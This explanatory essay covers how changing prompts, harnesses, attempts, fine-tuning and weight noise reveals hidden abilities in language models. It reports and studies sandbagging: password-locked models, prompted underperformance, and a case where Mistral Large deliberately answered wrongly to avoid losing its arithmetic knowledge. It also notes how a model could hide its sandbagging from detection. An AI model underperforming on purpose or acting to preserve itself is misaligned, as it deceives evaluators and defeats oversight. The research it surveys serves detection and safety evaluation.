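The mildest way to perturb a language model is to change the test conditions without changing its weights. An experimenter can reword the instructions, add worked examples, provide a tool such as a code interpreter, allow more time for reasoning, or let the model try again. Because its weights stay the same, the model learns nothing lasting between tests. If it does better in the second test, either the first setup limited its performance or the second supplied part of the solution.

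A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and its test setup, much as Clever Hans's results reflected both the horse and his questioner. An important part of the setup is the *harness*, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls what it sees next. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next except what the harness or the model's provider passes back to it.

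### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games. On each turn, the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, the score for each level is calculated by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

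In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The run with the adapted harness cost $4,100 instead of $24,200.

According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when a conversation gets too long, replaces older material with a summary (*compaction*).

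OpenAI had already studied these two features in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did badly at simple-looking games, so OpenAI's researchers suspected the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of later models support this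 result.

The adaptation mostly removed an obstacle. It gave no information about the answer, since neither setting contains anything about the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made a similar distinction in a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. The human testers kept their memories from one move to the next, so in this respect the adapted harness is the fairer comparison with people.

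The standard score still reflects a model's skill at choosing what to write down. The standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and a model that took perfect notes could do without its earlier reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra is evidently worse at choosing what to write down than at working out games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail for an earlier version, which the foundation tested with different amounts of reasoning:

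| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affects how well the model plays, though someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that it needs a great deal. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

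Surprisingly, a little reasoning did worse than none with the standard harness. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which it can use later, while a model with a little does its thinking where the standard harness loses it. Preserving private reasoning also doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement with the adapted harness. If the model did no private reasoning at the setting in the first row, its jump from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from how the adapted harness handled the rest of the conversation.

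The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with retained reasoning and compaction but reached only 38.3% on the public games.

### When the harness supplies the skill

Some harnesses do more than preserve a model's memory. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which shows that the model could read the grids and control the game once it had a suitable strategy. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness, which suggests that the strategy in the first game came largely from the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores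 100% on every public game by replaying a human's moves, which requires no ability from the model.

*Schema* (2026) describes a harness that lies between these extremes. The model writes a program that predicts how the game behaves, and the harness checks each revision against earlier observations. In one game, an unchecked revision predicted the current level better, but its agreement with earlier observations fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The final checked version reproduced 99.6% of them. The paper concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge. Checking a theory against old observations gives the model no hints about any particular game, but it is a large part of good investigation, and the harness required it. The result is therefore good evidence about the model and harness together, but weaker evidence about what the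 model would do by itself.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve all of the games also depends on how one counts. The foundation gave each game to ten people and considered it for inclusion if at least two completed it. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games. Researchers often score language models in a similarly generous way, giving them many attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt works.

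### Trying a hundred times

As in the derivation of the rule of three, a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 18% after 10 attempts, 87% after 100 and over 99% after 256. A test that allows only one attempt would make this model look nearly incapable. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts *pass@k*.

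The formula applies to a single problem, and applying it to a benchmark's average score can give the wrong result. If a model scores 2% because it has a 2% chance of solving each problem, it will solve about 87% of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. If it scores 2% because it always solves one problem in 50 and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 2% after 100 attempts. Plotting pass@k against k helps distinguish these cases.

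A success is also of little use unless someone can recognize it. In 100 attempts at p = 0.02, the model produces about two right answers and 98 wrong ones, and a person who picks one at random is back to a 2% chance. Taking the most common answer works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. A checker has to be very reliable too. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Then an answer that passes is right with probability

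0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 67%.

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the figure falls to 17%. Repeated attempts therefore work best in fields such as programming, where one can run the code, and formal mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof.

When a model gets more attempts, guessing can raise its success rate just as a hidden skill would. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, 100 random guesses will include the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. In some mathematics competitions the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses will include it about 64% of the time. To guard against this, ARC-AGI-3's designers set a threshold that random actions should solve a new level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though the standard is looser for some of the deliberately easy opening levels.

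### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The main evidence in a dispute about how language models learn to reason now comes from repeated attempts. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of output that succeeded more probable. Models trained this way do much better on mathematics and programming. The dispute is over whether the training teaches them something new or makes them do more often what they could already do occasionally.

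In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

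A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises this to 90% for the first and lowers it to zero for the second. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which the models solved less than 5% of the time. The original model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on one benchmark, and for five of the six they could judge from a harder competition. The original model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

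For comparison, the study's researchers trained a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, and the trained model beat its original version at every number of attempts. The measure can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Its researchers counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that the training helped at every number of attempts. The objection is serious for mathematics, where answers are short and Yue and colleagues checked only a few dozen problems by hand. It is weaker for programming, where the curves crossed in the same way and a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

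*The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes, like Yue and colleagues, that current reinforcement learning practice mostly preserves the set of problems a model can solve. It also reports the opposing view that this happens only in specialized fields where the original model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add a good deal elsewhere. More recent work cited in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) again suggests that the training mainly activates or rearranges latent capabilities.

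The formula for repeated attempts helps explain why the limit might exist. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training gives it eight, the chance that any of them earns a reward is less than 0.1%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore provide no reward to learn from. It argues that a curriculum, which arranges the order of the training problems, can get a model past the limit. It tests this by checking whether the trained model solves problems that the original could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

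Even that test cannot show that the original model lacked the ability. By the rule of three, failing 1,024 times only puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on its success rate. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing at random would eventually produce a correct solution if given enough attempts. The question therefore has a useful answer only for a number of attempts that someone could realistically run. A skill that appears once in 500 attempts is a capability if a person can run 500 attempts and recognize the success. Training that raises the rate to one in two may not make any new problems solvable, but it makes the skill usable where no checker exists.

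Yue and colleagues did not settle whether much more training would let a model surpass the original. They note that game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning have discovered strategies of their own.

### Changing the question

More tools and attempts usually raise the estimate of what a model can do. Changing the names, numbers or wording of a question often lowers it, by removing a shortcut. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training may recall the answers. Suppose it remembers the answers to a fraction m of the questions and can work out a fraction s of the others. Its score on the original questions is

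m + (1 − m)s,

but on new versions that it has not seen, the score is only s. If a model falls from 80% to 60%, then s is 0.6 and m is 0.5, so it had remembered half the answers. This calculation assumes that the new versions are equally hard. Replacing 12 × 5 with 127 × 58 tests arithmetic as well as memory, so the experimenter should also give both versions to people who have seen neither.

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on school mathematics problems, and the models' scores fell when only the numbers changed. Those models are now old, and current ones may not fail in the same way.

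A model's familiarity with the test remains a problem, though. In the earlier ARC benchmarks, digits stand for colours. While solving one of these tasks, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that the model's training included a good deal of ARC material.

Tests can guard against recalled answers by replacing the whole question instead of a few details. ARC-AGI-3's private games have little overlap with its public ones, and their designers avoided similarities to existing video games. GPT-6.2 Astra was scored on games of this kind, so recalled answers are unlikely to explain its results. A model could still have practised on many games of the same general type. Skill gained this way would be real, but narrower than the ability to cope with any unfamiliar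 situation.

### Moving the answers around

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question leaves its content unchanged, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) found that it could change models' performance by between 13% and 85%. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, reordered options to study how a model underperforms when told to.

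Cacioli gave three small models 2,000 questions with ten options each. Every model answered each question four times, twice honestly and twice under an instruction to underperform. In each condition, the options appeared once in their original order and once rotated by a random number of places. When the models answered honestly, rotation changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. This is a milder test than the 2024 one, because rotation keeps neighbouring options together.

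Only Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, clearly obeyed the instruction to underperform. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. If it had been identifying the right answers and avoiding them, it would have scored below the 10% expected from guessing. Instead, it had a habit of choosing letters near the middle of the list:

| Llama-3-8B when told to underperform | Original order | Rotated order |
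| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose E | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| Chose F | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| Chose G | 12.1% | 12.8% |

Rotating the answers put different content at every letter, but the model's letter preferences barely changed. After rotation, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% of the time when it was at A. This makes it unlikely that the model favored E only because the original order happened to put tempting wrong answers there.

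Cacioli's main preregistered test nevertheless gave an ambiguous result. It required the model to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half the questions, but the model did so on only 37.3%. On 19.7%, it chose the same answer under its new letter. The threshold was too strict to detect a loose habit of favoring certain letters, because a model that drew letters at random with the frequencies in the table would have chosen the same letter both times on only about 31% of questions.

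The model was still using its knowledge. It chose E 72.1% of the time when E was correct. If it had ignored the content, it would have chosen E about 50% of the time whether or not E was correct. It seems to have combined a preference for certain letters with some use of the answers' content.

Cacioli suggests that an uneven spread of answer letters could be an easy-to-check warning sign of sandbagging, since the check requires no access to a model's weights. The evidence so far comes from one small model under one very explicit instruction, and nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would produce the same pattern in a model that was trying its best. A more capable model could also choose wrong answers by their content and spread them evenly over the letters, in which case rotating the options would not reveal the sandbagging.

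## Language models tested after a little training

A short fine-tuning run is a stronger perturbation than a new prompt because it changes the model's weights. It may reveal a skill or teach one, and how quickly the model improves helps distinguish the two. If a model's score on new questions jumps after five examples, and a model without the skill would need thousands to learn it, the skill was probably there already.

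### Measuring how much the training supplied

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a hidden skill and a model without it can start with the same score. It proposes telling the two apart by how much useful information each takes from its training examples.

Their measure uses the model's *loss*, which is high when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. If that probability was p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit. The researchers record the loss on each of n examples just before the model trains on it. The *excess description length* is then

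EDL = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) − nL,

where L₁ to Lₙ are those losses and L is the trained model's average loss on new questions.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Both begin by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit, and after 100 examples both have a loss of 0.1 bits. The first model reaches 0.1 bits after one example. Its losses add up to 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 0.9 bits. The second improves in equal steps, so its losses add up to 55 bits and its EDL is 45 bits. It took 50 times as much information from the same examples, which suggests that it had more to learn.

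A single example can be enough if the model only needs to learn what the experimenter wants. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", where "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct responses. One example shows which kind of response to give, but it helps only a model that can already add.

*Bits That Count* applied the measure to models of several families and sizes. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to unlock much of the model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how many weights training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands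 to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text, which leaves very little room for a new skill.

A model that knows the answers may first have to learn to write them in the required format. Learning the format produces a quick early gain, even if the rest of the task takes much longer to learn. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training procedure, so two models are comparable only if they were trained the same way.

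### Models with a password

To test how well fine-tuning reveals hidden skills, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. These *password-locked models* perform well only when the prompt contains a particular password.

The researchers took models of about 7 billion weights and trained them to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the answers of a much weaker model when it didn't. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. It doesn't help solve the problem, so the score with the password measures what the model can do, and the score without it measures the model's default behaviour. The researchers then tried to restore the higher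 score by fine-tuning the models without the password.

Three of the four main tasks required written answers: programming, competition mathematics and explaining what was wrong with a program. On these, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The fourth task, a multiple-choice test of many subjects called MMLU, required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest it needed more because each example was less informative. The correct letter out of four gives a guessing model only 2 bits, while every line of a written solution shows the model what kind of answer to produce.

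The demonstrations might have taught the models the skills instead of unlocking skills they already had. The weak models provide a rough control for this, because they still did badly after the researchers fine-tuned them on good answers to hundreds of problems or more. But most of them were much smaller than the locked models, so they may have been worse at learning. The researchers also trained locked models on the weak models' answers. This slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks, presumably because almost any training can disturb a lock, but the effect was too small to explain most of the recovery.

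Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. Training on demonstrations from one part of a benchmark usually improved performance on the other parts about as much as training on demonstrations from the whole benchmark did, often even when each part had its own password.

The failures mostly came from poor demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, no matter how many answers they were trained on. On the task of explaining faulty programs, even correct reference explanations left a large gap, probably because the models could not imitate them well. Explanations from the researchers' own strong model nearly closed that gap.

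This could be a serious problem if a model's hidden skills exceed those of the people testing it, since nobody could then write good demonstrations. If someone can still recognize a good answer, reinforcement learning is an alternative. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty programs. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked models imitated a model so weak that they seldom produced a correct solution to reward. Models trained on a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps than models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

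Password locks may be easier to undo than other causes of underperformance. The main experiments added each lock to a model that had already learned the skill. In a simplified task, very small models that were locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. A real model might also fail to show a skill for more complicated reasons than a missing password, or have had less training in it than these models.

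### When a few examples are not enough

Later tests have given more mixed results. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared several ways of recovering suppressed skills, including putting five worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuning all the model's weights on a small number of examples.

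Some of their models were ordinary ones prompted to underperform. The others were password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had built, including two with extra training meant to make the lock harder to break.

| Model | Why it underperformed | Score with five examples in the prompt | Score after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-24B | Instruction | 15.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Instruction | 73.0% | 63.6% |
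| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral, base version | Password lock | 57.8% | 28.2% |
| Mistral, instruction-trained version | Password lock | 51.4% | 17.8% |
| Mistral, base version | Reinforced lock | 26.8% | 58.4% |
| Mistral, instruction-trained version | Reinforced lock | 28.1% | 29.4% |

Neither method was reliably better. An evaluator using only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated the models with ordinary locks, and one using only examples in the prompt would have badly underestimated Mistral-24B. The low scores after fine-tuning are less surprising given the earlier MMLU result, since these were also multiple-choice tests.

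Fine-tuning results also varied between runs. The table's score for Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on four examples, is the average of five runs with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Results varied less with more examples. One failed run on a handful of examples is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

### Ordinary models improve too

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably a sharp improvement after seeing one example indicates that a model was holding back. A team of evaluators received five models and had to work out which were underperforming. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did better on some tests when given a password. The other three had no such password.

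The evaluators' most useful method was to fine-tune a model repeatedly on one correct answer from a stronger model and keep the version that improved most on the test. After this training, Cedar always scored higher than it did with its password. Oak underperformed on only one test, a set of computer security challenges. The evaluators ran out of time to try the method on that test, but a later check showed it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

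Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so the other 22 or so did not come from removing the lock. The model may have been bad at using the test's tools until it saw an example, or it may have learned something from the example. Someone without the password who attributed the whole improvement to sandbagging would have estimated nearly three times as much sandbagging as there was.

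Models without a lock sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the evaluators still wrongly believed it was sandbagging. An ordinary model they used for comparison gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Keeping the best of many versions probably exaggerated these gains a little, since some versions score well by luck.

In tic-tac-toe, training on one demonstration raised most of the models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Because the training supplied the winning moves, the high scores are almost no evidence of skill at the game.

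The evaluators also trained models on one task and tested them on another, hoping to remove a general habit of underperforming without teaching the second task. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and training it on an example from the science test raised its score by 17 points on the security challenges and 41 in tic-tac-toe. Oak, which was also underperforming, did not improve on the security challenges after training on examples from other tasks. The ordinary comparison model, which was not underperforming, gained as much on the reasoning problems from a programming example as from a reasoning example. Whether a model improved on a second task therefore did not reliably show whether it had been underperforming.

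Fine-tuning on the task was better at restoring performance than at explaining why it had been low. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model can do. However, both locked models came from the same original model, and their designers had directly trained them to underperform. A model that chose to underperform for its own reasons might respond differently.

### Knowledge that comes back

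Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as information that could help someone make a biological weapon. This is called *unlearning* and usually involves further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. A low score on questions about that data doesn't show that unlearning succeeded, because the model may have kept the knowledge and learned not to use it.

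A little more training can help show whether unlearning erased facts or only hid them. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a Llama model with 3 billion weights unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 10% or 30% of them, and tested it on the rest. The model substantially recovered facts it had not been retrained on.

Harmless text can have a similar effect. In *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on general-purpose data. The paper also compares retraining texts that were more or less closely related to the forgotten material. All of them restored some knowledge, but texts with more overlap restored more.

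*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that existing unlearning methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. The evidence is strongest when the retraining text could not have taught the answers. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method, instead tests models by retraining them on the forgotten material itself. This weakened the unlearning from both its own method and a competing one. The test is useful for measuring how easily someone with the original data could undo the unlearning, but it is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge because a model that had never seen the data would also have learned from it.

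The best control is therefore a model that never saw the relevant data, like the naive animals described earlier. These invented scores show how two kinds of retraining might affect each model:

| Model | Before retraining | After harmless text | After the forgotten facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearned the facts | 25% | 55% | 85% |
| Never saw the facts | 25% | 27% | 80% |

Training on harmless text raises the first model's score by 30 points and the second's by 2, so about 28 points depend on something left over from the original training. Training on the forgotten facts raises the scores by 60 and 55 points, so nearly all of that improvement could be new learning. Without the second row, the 60-point gain would look like stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than the 30-point gain, although it is much weaker evidence.

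*Rethinking Benign Relearning* uses the same comparison to define the problem. A model retrained without the forgotten material should ideally not produce it after harmless fine-tuning, but unlearned models tend to recover it. The comparison is also useful when the facts used for retraining differ from those tested, as in *Erase or Hide?*, because one fact can help a model guess another.

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, but researchers can avoid it by using invented facts. *BLADE*, for example, uses TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. A copy of the model from before it learned about those authors can serve as the control.

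The control is especially important for powerful perturbations. *SoK* warns about a method that feeds a model optimized numbers in place of words. This method can make a model produce information it has never seen, presumably because the numbers themselves can carry the information. If the method also works on the control model, its success on the unlearned model is not evidence that the unlearned model remembered anything.

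### Fine-tuning before a release

Anyone can download and fine-tune an *open-weight* model, and the developer cannot take it back. Before releasing one, a developer needs to know whether someone could afford to fine-tune it until it shows a dangerous skill. For this purpose, it matters little whether the training would reveal the skill or teach it.

OpenAI studied this question for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they call *malicious fine-tuning*. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player finds hidden text by exploiting a weakness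 in a computer system.

According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that in both fields gpt-oss-120b fell short of "High" capability, a danger threshold in the company's safety framework.

This is more reassuring the better the fine-tuning was. METR (2025), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. One recommendation was to use training data more like ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI added a set of procedures with errors inserted by o3. With less relevant training data, the estimate of what an attacker could achieve might have been too low.

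METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a model's score on this one might decide whether it counted as High. An early version of the test overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. A model that refuses to answer gets the same low score as one that lacks the ability, but an attacker may be able to remove the refusals with little training.

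The estimate also depends on how much computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed an attacker would have, so it does not cover anyone with greater resources. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Reviewers could recommend only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, a deadline that an attacker would not have.

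The conclusion also depends on where the threshold is. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological and chemical capability in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can compare the model's scores with other models' scores, but they cannot check how close it came to the High threshold.

A worst-case estimate of this kind is the best result one team achieved with a particular set of data, methods and tests. OpenAI has more expertise and better training tools than most attackers, so its result may be a reasonable upper limit for what those attackers could do soon after the release. That limit is less reliable for a well-funded group, or for anyone using better fine-tuning methods developed later.

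## Language models tested with noise and changed internal activity

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to produce better answers, so it may supply part of the skill it seems to reveal. Random changes to the weights contain no information about the answers. They usually make a model worse, but if the model is suppressing a skill, a little damage may disable the suppression before it destroys the skill.

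### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Record the model's score on a benchmark with its weights unchanged.
2. Add Gaussian noise, which means adding to every weight a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Record the score again.
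3. Repeat for values of σ from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001. Above 0.01 the models became incoherent.
4. Repeat the whole sweep with five random seeds, each of which produces different noise.
5. Divide the best score by the score from step 1.

The *improvement ratio* is the score of a model's best noisy version divided by the model's score without noise. If a model scores 30% without noise and the best of its roughly 500 noisy versions scores 60%, the ratio is 2.

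Most of the underperforming models in the study were following an instruction to do badly, and two were password-locked. Their ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.29. The same models had ratios of 1.00 to 1.14 when they received honest instructions or the password. The underperforming version had the higher ratio in all 24 comparisons.

Tice and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to judge from the ratio alone whether a model was underperforming. They tested it each time on a model left out of training, and its accuracy averaged 96.2%. This average weights all models equally, although one contributed 50 cases and another only six. Weighting the reported accuracies by number of cases gives about 95%, far above the 50% expected from guessing.

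Mistral Large underperformed without being told to. It was instructed to use its "absolute maximum capabilities" on school mathematics problems, but it also saw a note in which the developers said that if it scored above 5%, they would not release it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. The model got about 20 of 30 problems right, and in some of its written reasoning it explained that it was giving a wrong answer to stay below the threshold. Two noisy versions got all 30 right, and neither mentioned the incentive. The improvement ratio was 1.515, compared with 1.075 in a control where the note penalized low scores instead.

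The perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. A model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would get all 30 right about five times in a million, so even 500 attempts would have a 0.3% chance of producing a perfect score. However, the experiment covers one model in one contrived setting, and deleting a phrase about monitoring from the instructions restored full performance without any noise.

### When random guessing looks like recovery

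The improvement ratio has a flaw that matters most for multiple-choice tests. A model that knows the answers to four-choice questions but follows an instruction to get them wrong might score 5%. If noise then destroys both its knowledge and its ability to follow the instruction, it will guess at random and score about 25%. The improvement ratio is 5, even though random guessing reveals no hidden capability.

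In general, if b is the undisturbed score and c is the score from guessing, noise that only randomizes the answers gives a ratio of

c / b,

which can be as large as one likes if b is small enough. To show that knowledge has survived, the noisy model has to score clearly above c.

Tice and colleagues' main table gives ratios without the scores behind them, so it doesn't show directly which results pass this check. The largest ratio was 10.286, for Phi-3-medium on a set of science questions. If the set had 100 questions, as shortened versions of such benchmarks usually do, this fits a rise from 7% to an average of 72%. Guessing would raise the score only to about 25%, a ratio of 3.6, so a score of 72% would be strong evidence that the model knew the answers. Ratios between 2 and 3 are harder to judge, since a ratio of 2.5 could be a rise from 10% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, or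 from 30% to 75%.

Several other results avoid the problem. The answers to the mathematics problems are numbers, which a random guess almost never gets right. On the multiple-choice tests, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were told to get about three quarters of the questions wrong, which is already the score expected from guessing. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B had to keep its score below a stated limit, and noise improved its performance by more than 10% for every limit below 70%. When the limit was 50% or 60% and the model was scoring near it, random answers would have lowered the score.

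A score far below chance can also be evidence of a hidden capability, even without added noise. A model guessing at random on 100 four-choice questions has less than a one in 8 million chance of getting five or fewer right. A model that scores this low must usually be able to tell which answer is right, unless it is refusing to answer or writing its answers in a form the scoring program can't read.

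### The best of 500 scores

Taking the best of many scores also exaggerates the improvement. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 100 questions, its score will vary by about 5 percentage points from one test to the next. The best of 500 independent tests will be about 65%, a ratio of 1.3, even if nothing about the model has changed. The effect on the ratio is larger for weaker models:

| Chance of a right answer | Typical best of 500 scores on 100 questions | Improvement ratio |
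| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 91% | 1.14 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 38% | 1.5 |

These figures exaggerate the bias in a real noise sweep, because every version answers the same questions and versions with little noise give nearly the same answers. But the last column shows that the same amount of luck produces a larger ratio when the starting score is low, so an honest model with a high score is a poor control for an underperforming model with a low one. A better control would be a weaker model that gets the same low score without underperforming.

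The simplest remedy is to use one set of questions to choose the best noise and another to report its score. Choosing among 500 versions gives the experimenter at most about 9 bits of information from the first set of answers, and luck on those questions does not carry over to the second set.

### An independent reproduction

A participant in ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. According to *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, the model answered 350 school mathematics questions under an honest prompt and under a prompt to underperform, at five noise levels and with ten random seeds. With some seeds, noise raised the underperforming model's score. Sometimes a small amount of noise lowered the model's score and a larger amount of the same noise raised it.

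The model had mostly underperformed by skipping its step-by-step reasoning and just writing down a number. Across the noisy versions, accuracy was closely related to how rarely this happened, so noise seems to have helped mainly by making the model start reasoning again. The prompt to underperform had also told the model to think step by step, so asking for reasoning had not been enough to reveal its real mathematical ability.

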